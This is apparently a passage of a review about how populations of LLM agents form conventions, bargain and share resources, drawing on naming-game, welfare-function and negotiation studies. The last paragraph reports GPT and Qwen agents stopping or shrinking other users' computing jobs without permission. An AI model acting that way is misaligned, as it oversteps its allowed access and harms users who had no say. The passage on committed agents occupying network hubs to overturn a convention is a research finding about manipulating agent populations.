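Querying a language model for every move is too expensive for very large populations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the game from probabilities recorded in advance. With two names and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so the team could record how likely a model was to say each name in every state. The simulations closely matched populations of live models.

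The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". The larger the population, the more often it settled on the word that the agents' responses favoured. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose that word. This size ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". A chance run of early matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in large groups chance averages out and the bias in the agents' responses determines the result.

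Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A developer who tested one agent, or even a pair, would have predicted the wrong convention for these larger groups.

Different models can favour opposite words even when their first choices are nearly the same. Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". Adding agents makes each population more predictable but doesn't bring their conventions closer together. An agent moved from a settled Qwen population to a settled GPT-4o population would at first mismatch with almost everyone.

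Population size has a different effect when agents can see everyone's choices. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which agents had no memory and got no reward for agreeing. They still tended to copy the majority, but agreement became very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. In the naming game, by contrast, nearly all the large populations agreed. The exceptions were Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

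### Who meets whom

Agents in a real system usually deal with some partners far more than others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each agent had three neighbours. Some networks mixed the agents well, while others had tight clusters with few links between them. Agents remembered 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They ran 432 simulations, and the table shows how many pairings passed before the number of names in use stopped changing much.

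| Network | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered | 926 | 190 |

The quick result in the bottom right reflects agreement within clusters. With long memories, each cluster rapidly settled on its own name and kept it, so the population as a whole stayed divided. About 89% of pairings in these networks still ended in a match, because most neighbours belonged to the same cluster. Partners can therefore have a high success rate even when the population has several incompatible conventions. Agents that linked clusters did worst because they kept meeting partners who used different names.

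*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulations to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the probabilities recorded for the group-size study. Giving each agent only four neighbours slowed agreement by up to 12 times compared with letting any two agents meet, but it rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network.

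When any two of 100,000 GPT-4o agents could meet, they always settled on "she" over "he", but with only four neighbours each they always settled on "he". A sparse network also helped Llama agents agree on either "young" or "old", which large populations never did when any two agents could meet. The network stopped helping when the simulation kept reshuffling each agent's neighbours, so the effect depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

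Network structure matters more for an attacker trying to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents in networks of 10,000 where a few agents, the hubs, had far more connections than the rest. The median critical mass was about 3%, or some 260 agents, when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. The average for hubs was 9%, well above the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn even from the hubs.

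Tests in which every agent can meet every other often make a convention look more stable than it would be on a network. In Phi-4 populations, randomly placed committed agents had to make up 29% of a fully mixed population to overturn the stronger word, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. In Llama populations, the required share was 24% with full mixing and 31% with four neighbours, so developers can't apply a general correction to results from fully mixed tests.

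### Populations with more than one model

In all the experiments by Flint Ashery, Flint, Mehdizadeh, Passaro and their colleagues, each population consisted of copies of one model. The agents therefore had different experiences but responded to the same experience in the same way. These studies show how a convention can form without a central authority, but they don't show whether agents from different developers would form one together, or whose convention would prevail.

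Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took a step toward studying mixed populations by giving 240 of their Gemini agents' memories to two other models and asking each for the next choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 94.2% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. Agents this similar could probably coordinate, but their small differences could still affect which name wins, since a lean of five percentage points was enough to decide the winner in the example with Q and M.

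*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested mixed populations in naming games across seven model families. The stronger model's convention took over, and within a family, stronger models had more influence. The proposed explanation is that language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and this tendency is stronger in larger models. A weaker model that wavers after a mismatch would then adapt to a stronger one that doesn't, much as it would to a committed minority.

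Groups that mix models can also agree in a looser task. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, small communities of agents had to coin names for things. Communities that mixed four developers' models formed a name in 97% of sessions, compared with 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone and 79% for Solar Pro 4 alone. A session counted as a success if just two agents reported the same name at the end, a much weaker requirement than agreement across the whole group.

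## Bach or Stravinsky with unequal payoffs

In the naming game, agents gain the same from every name. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players also want to match, but each has a favourite. Two people want to go to a concert together, and A prefers Bach while B prefers Stravinsky. (Older texts call the game Battle of the Sexes.)

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
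| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The delivery robots that preferred different sides of the corridor had these same payoffs, and a public coin toss again gives each player 2.5 on average. The coin toss is hard to object to because no other arrangement has a higher total payoff, and because the players are in mirror-image positions, so a rule that ignores who is who must treat them alike. Players who meet repeatedly can get the same result by taking turns.

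A small change to the payoffs removes the easy answer.

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are still Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank in opposite orders, so this is still a bargaining problem. But a coin toss now gives A an average of 3 and B only 1.5. B could object that A gets twice as much, while A could object that the total is 4.5 when it could be 5.

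In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue that separately trained agents can fail in asymmetric games like this one even if every developer tries to be fair, because there are several reasonable ideas of fairness.

### Four welfare functions

A welfare function scores an outcome by combining the players' payoffs. Stastny and colleagues list four standard ones. Three measure each player's gain over the payoff they would get if bargaining failed. That payoff is 0 for both players here.

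| Welfare function | Rule | Choice in this game | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximize the sum of payoffs | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Maximize the smaller gain | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Maximize the product of the gains | Even coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Give both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain | Even coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

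To check these choices, suppose a public coin picks Bach with probability $\lambda$. A then expects $2 + 2\lambda$ and B expects $2 - \lambda$. The sum is $4 + \lambda$, which is highest when the coin always picks Bach. The smaller payoff is B's, which is highest when the coin never picks Bach. The product is

$$(2+2\lambda)(2-\lambda) = 4 + 2\lambda - 2\lambda^2$$

which peaks at $\lambda = \tfrac12$, where it is $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$. Either concert on its own gives a product of 4, so without a coin the Nash function can't separate them. The even coin toss also satisfies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, since A gets 3 out of a possible 4 and B gets 1.5 out of a possible 2.

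All four functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change an outcome's score, and all four select Pareto-optimal outcomes. These two requirements exclude some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is Pareto-optimal, but swapping the names turns it into (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). No impartial function that counts higher payoffs as better can therefore score it above the first.

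The functions also differ in whether the units matter. If B's payoffs are recorded in units half as large, B's numbers double and the game becomes 4, 2 against 2, 4. The sums are now equal, and the egalitarian choice moves from Stravinsky to the coin toss. If B's original numbers triple, Stravinsky has the larger sum. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices stay at the even coin toss in every case. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions therefore make sense only if A's and B's payoffs are comparable, and they give each principal a reason to misreport its payoffs.

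Outcomes that nobody chooses can also affect which outcome a rule selects. Suppose the players could pick a third concert that pays A 6 and B nothing. The Nash choice is unchanged. But A's largest possible gain is now 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 3.6 and B 1.2, which is less for B than without the third concert.

The last property concerns whether anyone loses when a payoff rises. Suppose Bach originally gave A only 2.5, so that the sum and product of the payoffs were both higher for Stravinsky, and B got 2. If A's payoff for Bach then rises to 4, B falls to 1 under the utilitarian function and 1.5 under the Nash function, but stays at 2 under the egalitarian function. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects everyone from this kind of loss, but in this example it lowers B's payoff from about 1.71 to 1.5. The rule guarantees only that A, whose payoff rose,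 does not lose.

None of the four welfare functions has every property, so two careful developers could choose different ones. Normative disagreement occurs when agents are trained to follow different welfare functions that are each reasonable. In this game, A's principal happens to earn the most under the utilitarian function and B's under the egalitarian one. An agent's play therefore doesn't reveal whether its developer chose the welfare function on principle or for the higher payoff.

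### Agents trained on different welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues tested agents in four repeated games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour, so they do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

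The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the concert game with payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, 2. The other is a new version of the Coin Game with two coins on the grid at a time, a cooperation coin and a disagreement coin. The players can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the disagreement coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff. A function that also penalizes inequality favours letting the player who benefits less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

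The team used two learning algorithms, ordinary policy gradient and Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A policy-gradient learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, whereas a LOLA learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change its partner's next update. The designer doesn't give LOLA a welfare function.

The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does need one. It trains a cooperative policy that maximizes the chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that keeps the partner's reward as low as possible. The agent follows the cooperative policy until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents on the plain sum and others on

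$$w^{IA} = V_1 + V_2 - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|e_1 - e_2|$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' expected total rewards, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running totals that give recent rewards more weight, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for inequality.

Scoring the agents by a single welfare function would have favoured those trained on it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave each pair its highest score under any of the welfare functions the agents used, where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result. A low score means the pair did badly under all of these functions.

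In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

The LOLA agents in the concert game failed in cross-play even though nobody had given them a standard of fairness. Some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues sorted these agents by the welfare function their behaviour happened to maximize, but chance in training is enough to explain the difference, as it was for the corridor robots. Two developers could therefore face an apparent dispute over fairness even if neither had taken a position on it.

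The agents also didn't always learn the standard they were given. In the concert game, some runs trained on the sum ended at Stravinsky, and the team discarded them. In the new Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents ended up close to egalitarian. The team labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian" and found little extra failure between the two groups. The clearest evidence that different standards cause failure therefore comes from the tit-for-tat agents.

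These experiments are five years old and used small networks in simple games. They show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would occur with current agents. Newer experiments with the concert game mostly use language models, whose standards come from their training and prompts instead of an explicit formula.

### Flexible agents and the price of flexibility

Tit-for-tat agents can mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. In the new Coin Game, some agents punished partners for moves that were meant to serve an impartial welfare function. To address this, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They define a norm as the policies that comply with it, a test for deviations, and a punishment.

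An agent using their version of tit-for-tat accepts a set of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only after ruling out this kind of disagreement. Suppose two agents in the concert game each accept both concerts and choose again at random after every mismatch. They have a 50% chance of matching on each attempt, so they lose only one round on average before they settle.

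The table shows scores in the new Coin Game. Rows list the welfare functions the first player accepts, and columns list those the second player accepts.

| | Sum only | Inequality-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second player accepts both functions, and to 0.91 if the first player does.

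Disagreement caused a collapse in only one of the two arrangements. A plausible explanation is that the first player benefits more from the shared coin. If the second player takes its own coin as compensation, a first player that follows the sum treats this as defection and punishes it. If the functions are swapped, the first player would allow compensation, but the second would never take it, so nothing would trigger punishment.

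A flexible agent can end up with the outcome the other principal prefers, though. Suppose A accepts both concerts and B accepts only Stravinsky. A keeps choosing again until it picks Stravinsky, and from then on both get 2. A's principal does better than it would with endless mismatches, but B's principal gets its favourite outcome just because its agent accepts fewer options. Each developer can foresee this, so each has a reason to make its agent less flexible.

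Stastny and colleagues show that no design can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose A's agent follows a norm of always choosing Bach, B's agent follows a norm of always choosing Stravinsky, and each norm would be an equilibrium if both players followed it. When the two agents meet, B can't earn more than 1, because otherwise B would gain by choosing Stravinsky when A expects Bach, and A's norm wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, A can't earn more than 2. These limits are two-thirds of what the coin toss would give, so the players lose at least a third of that value.

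A can discourage exploitation by giving in only some of the time. If A switches to Stravinsky in half the rounds when B insists on it, B earns 1 on average, the same as it would get by accepting Bach, so B gains nothing by insisting. But A also earns only 1, compared with 2 if it always gave in. Both principals bear this loss even if B's developer sincerely believes that equal payoffs are fair.

Without such care, agents can do far worse than two-thirds. Stastny and colleagues prove that agents that follow different welfare functions and permanently punish any deviation can end up punishing each other forever. In the concert game, A punishes B most severely by always choosing Bach, which limits B to 1, and B punishes A most severely by always choosing Stravinsky. When both punish, they therefore make the same choices as when each insists on its preferred concert, and both get 0.

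All of this assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, since principals often have reasons to hide their preferences. Their flexible agents also choose from a short list of welfare functions that the designers wrote in advance. The researchers suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, which might also help with disagreements that no welfare function can express, such as different beliefs about the world.

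### Language models in the concert game

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play ten rounds with payoffs of 10 and 7. The models also played against simple programs, including one that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game, and started with its partner's preferred option.

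GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round instead of taking turns, so it matched the alternating program only half the time. It earned 50 points and its partner earned 35, when each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had followed the pattern. The result was the same when the researchers changed the letters that named the options or described the payoffs as dollars or coins.

GPT-4 still scored better in this game than the other models did on average. It did well against programs that always chose the same option, and it sometimes went along with an older OpenAI model that often chose the option with the higher payoff for itself. But GPT-4 didn't cooperate with a partner that played fairly.

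The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 could predict the alternating pattern when asked but did not act on its prediction. A failure to understand its partner therefore doesn't explain why it didn't alternate. Akata and colleagues improved coordination by asking the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. The same prompt improved coordination with human players, who also became more likely to think they were playing with a person.

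*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) found a similar gap when it tested fifteen models that can process images on a visual game called Battle of the Colors. OpenAI's o3 predicted other players' next moves correctly 61.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, compared with 26.5% for random guessing. But on a scale where random play scores 0 and ideal play 100, o3 scored 16.7 and Gemini 33.8. Twelve of the other models scored between −0.5 and 4. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The game also tests spatial perception and planning, so the low scores don't come from bargaining alone.

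Some models coordinate better as they gain experience with a partner. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated fairly well from the first round and almost perfectly by the last. GPT-4o agents tended to choose opposite options at first but later reached moderate coordination. Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Newer models can also struggle, at least in one-round games, as copies of GPT-5.6 Luna did in Sinishaw and colleagues' study.

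The results for messages are much less encouraging here than in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, where messages worked very well. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick separately, with payoffs of 10 and 7. The prompts were in English, Arabic or Vietnamese and gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. In half the experiments, the agents exchanged one message before each choice.

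Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination. With messages, they improved only slightly and were less coordinated overall. Llama 4 agents improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, messages helped Llama 4 agents or at least did not hurt them, but in English and Arabic the agents often earned slightly more without messages. Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times and the confidence intervals are wide, so the differences between languages may not replicate.

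The contrast with the stag hunt makes sense even if the exact figures are unreliable. In the stag hunt, one outcome is best for everyone, so a message only has to convince each player that the other will choose it. In the concert game, the players have to decide who gives way. If each agent argues for its own favourite, they still disagree. If each offers to give way, they swap choices and still fail to match. The agents had enough space to reach an agreement, since their messages in the ten-round games typically ran to several hundred characters.

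There is less evidence about models from different developers. Affonso's comparison included this game, but its pooled matching rates don't show which model got its preferred outcome.

### When it pays to insist

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated the symmetric concert game, with payoffs of 3 and 2, between agents that learn and fixed agents, which don't. A fixed agent knows all the payoffs and chooses the option that would leave it best off if its partner made the best reply. The best reply to either option is to match it, so a fixed agent in A's position always chooses Bach, and one in B's position always chooses Stravinsky.

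The learners use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Some represent AI systems and maximize their average reward. Others represent people who are still learning the game, and weigh gains and losses according to prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses count for more than equal gains.

In the version where agents don't remember earlier rounds, the fixed agent got its favourite outcome against every learner. Against a partner that always chooses Bach, a learner in B's position gets 2 when it chooses Bach and 0 when it chooses Stravinsky. Its estimates move toward those values, so it learns to choose Bach. But when two fixed agents played each other, both earned 0. Each chose its own favourite in every round, because a fixed agent ignores its partner's past choices.

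Waldner and colleagues use the fixed agent to represent a well-informed human, but its advantage comes from not adapting, so an AI system can have it too. If a company trains a policy and deploys it without further learning, a partner that keeps learning will have to adapt to it.

With memory of the previous two rounds, some pairs of learners instead ended up choosing each concert about half the time. These frequencies alone don't show whether the learners were taking turns together, which would earn each 2.5 per round, or choosing independently, which would earn each only 1.25. Some outcomes also depended on which learner had which role. For example, when a simulated human and an AI learner swapped roles, they went from an even mix to settling on one concert.

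Insisting is worthwhile only if the partner gives in soon enough. Suppose A insists on Bach for $n$ rounds and B takes $m$ rounds to give in. A earns $3(n-m)$ by insisting and $2n$ by accepting Stravinsky from the start, so insisting is better if $m$ is less than a third of $n$. In a ten-round game, B has to give in within three rounds. Waldner and colleagues' simulations ran for 50,000 steps, so even a slow learner left the fixed agent plenty of time to benefit.

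The number of stubborn partners also matters. Suppose a share $s$ of potential partners always insist, while the rest are flexible: they give in to stubborn partners and use a coin toss to choose the outcome with each other. On average, a stubborn agent earns $3(1-s)$ and a flexible one earns $2s + 2.5(1-s)$, so insisting is better only if $s$ is below 20%. In the asymmetric game, where a player who gives in gets half of its best payoff, the same calculation gives a threshold of one-third for both players.

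Now suppose two developers decide how to train their agents before the agents meet. With the symmetric payoffs, they face this game:

| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent is flexible | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| A's agent insists | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A's developer does best to train a stubborn agent if B's is flexible, and a flexible one if B's is stubborn. The game has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other gives in, and each developer prefers the one in which its own agent insists. Unless they can agree beforehand, the developers therefore face the original bargaining problem again when they choose how to train their agents.

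Developers could also end up with two stubborn agents without intending to. An agent whose training partners are all still learning learns that insisting earns 3 and giving in earns only 2. If both developers train this way, each sees its agent do well in training, but both agents earn 0 when they meet. Ordinary self-play may not reveal this problem either, as it didn't for the corridor robots.

Waldner and colleagues also simulated Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each loses 10. The fixed agent again had the advantage over learners in the version without memory, and two fixed agents crashed every time. With these payoffs, driving straight is the better choice only if fewer than 10% of other drivers refuse to swerve. A larger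 crash penalty would lower that threshold, but a driver certain that the other will swerve would still gain by driving straight, whatever the penalty.

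## Agents that bargain and share on behalf of users

Haggling over a price is a bargaining problem like the concert game, but with many more equilibria. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price between these limits leaves both better off than no sale, and the price only determines how they divide a total gain of 40.

Suppose a seller values a bicycle at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. Each side's agent writes down one number without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. If both write 65, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 35, and neither agent can do better by changing its number alone. The seller's agent would lose the sale by asking for more and get a lower price by asking for less. The buyer's agent would lose the bicycle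 by bidding less and pay more by bidding higher. The same argument works for any other price between 60 and 100.

Separately trained agents can therefore expect different prices, much like robots that swerve to different sides. If the seller's agent asks for 95 and the buyer's agent bids 65, they make no sale and lose the 40. If their habits are reversed, the seller's agent asks for 65, the buyer's agent bids 95, and they trade at 80.

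Most of the welfare functions that gave different results in the concert game give the same price here. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions all give 80, while the utilitarian function doesn't favor any price because the two sides' total gain never changes. But these functions need both sides' limits as inputs, and each side usually keeps its limit private. Each side also gains by misstating its limit. If the seller's agent claims a minimum of 80 and the buyer's agent believes it, an equal split of the apparent gain moves the price to 90.

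Real haggling involves repeated offers, which can narrow the choice of equilibrium. In a 1982 model by Ariel Rubinstein, both sides know each other's limits and lose from delay, and there is only one equilibrium in which every threat is worth carrying out. If each round of delay shrinks the gain by 10%, whoever makes the first offer gets about 53% of it, so a seller who goes first gets about 81 for the bicycle. This result no longer holds when the limits are private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule can then guarantee every worthwhile sale unless an outsider subsidises the trade.

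### Skill and equilibrium selection

An agent that pays 95 for a bicycle may have failed to discover that the seller would have taken 70. In that case the agent lacked bargaining skill, because a better reply to that seller existed. Alternatively, the seller's agent may have been ready to walk away from anything below 95. In that case, paying 95 was the best reply, and the buyer did badly because of the equilibrium the two agents reached. Most studies record only the price, which is the same in both cases.

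Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. This was clearly a mistake, because no equilibrium includes a purchase that leaves the buyer worse off than walking away. The article also reports that buyers in retail negotiations paid around 2% more when their agent was weaker than the seller's than when the two were equally capable.

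### Fifteen thousand simulated sales

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 negotiate over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for the same 600 products. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of them. The seller posted a price, and the agents then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds without knowing each other's limits.

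The table shows each model's average share of the available gain when a worthwhile deal existed. The last two columns count failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Buyer, completed deals | Seller, completed deals | Buyer, all negotiations | Seller, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
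| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

At these rates, o3 would sell the bicycle for about 91 on average and DeepSeek-V3 for about 80. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up more of its remaining margin per round than any other seller, so its high opening price rarely lost it the sale. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest as a buyer but closed the fewest deals, 86.4% compared with 98.0% for o3.

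The prompt advised every model to open aggressively and concede gradually, so part of o3's lead may come from following this advice better than the others.

The models clearly differed in bargaining skill. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations. But a general difference in skill can't explain how copies of the same model divide the gain. The seller got 51.5% of the gain when DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself and 67.7% when o3 did. For the bicycle, those shares mean prices of about 81 and 87. This suggests that the models have different habits about what price to settle on, although o3 might be better at selling than at buying. A cleaner test would keep one agent's behaviour fixed and check whether the other could have got more from it.

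Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models in two stages, which pushed the models in opposite directions. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the larger model, selling to GPT-4.1, closed 97.3% of worthwhile sales and got 39.4% of the gain from them, an average of about 38% per negotiation. After the imitation stage, it got a much larger share of the gain but closed only 49.3% of worthwhile sales. Sellers trained this way got at most 68% of the gain in any price range, so the larger model averaged at most about 34% per negotiation, which left its principal worse off than before the training.

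Reinforcement learning raised the closing rate to 99.0%, but the seller's share fell back to 40.2%. The outcome reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss, so the agents learned to close deals. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller Qwen model sold at a loss in 6.5% of its negotiations with o3-mini, up from 0.25% after the imitation stage.

MIT Sloan describes a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. In over 180,000 negotiations, warmer agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones more often failed to reach a deal. This is compatible with o3's success, because an agent can open with a high price without being hostile, and o3 opened high but then conceded enough to sell.

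An offer can also gain an advantage by arriving first. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for simulated customers chose among proposals from competing businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave reply speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. This looks like a lack of skill on the customer's side, since an agent that compared the proposals could have done better even if the businesses had behaved the same way.

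### Real goods and users who did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then received $100 and traded without consulting them. The team ran four copies of the market. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, and each agent had an even chance of using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

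In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

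These estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents if both sides of a sale switched from Haiku to Opus. A better agent gets its user a better price, but this advantage disappears once everyone has an equally good agent. The extra deals that Opus agents made could be a more lasting benefit, but Haiku agents may otherwise have made those deals.

Users didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results of all four markets, so they may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. Outside an experiment, users see only one result, so they have even less to compare it with.

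Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sale price. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up, had employees' agents trade books and then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

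In both experiments, the agents also knew too little about their users, which is a separate problem from skill and equilibrium selection. After a short chat about reading tastes, the agents in Project Swap ordered 61% of book pairs as their users did, compared with 50% by chance. The market fell short mainly because of this lack of knowledge, not because the agents traded badly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

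All the agents in both projects were Claude models, so the results don't show what happens when agents from different developers have conflicting habits about price. The participants were also Anthropic employees, who may be unusually willing to let an AI system trade for them.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Agents that share a resource can waste it as well as divide it badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings when team members could message each other.

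| What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for adding code to a release | Value of code added in time, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a specific request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

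Principals can lose out even if every agent does exactly what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) proves that a game between such agents can have a single equilibrium that is almost as bad for the principals as the worst outcome. The prisoner's dilemma has this structure. A better method of choosing among equilibria wouldn't help in such a game, because it has only one.

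But much of the loss in *Worse Together* has simpler causes. In the computing setting, the users' jobs needed more than the budget allowed, so someone had to decide which to drop. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator.

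The release deadline comes closest to equilibrium selection. The agents had time to add most but not all of the code changes, and each user wanted their own included. Teams could have agreed on several orders for adding the changes, but the one they followed matched the order of value for only 19% to 49% of pairs of changes. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's priorities and had a lead announce which change to drop, which raised the team to 97% of the maximum value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all knew the priorities.

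A higher total doesn't mean every user gains. A user whose change comes last in the ranking gets nothing from a well-run queue and might have done better in a disorderly one. The same conflict arose in the computing setting, where GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, but the affected users had no say. Sonnet 5 agents interfered this way 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

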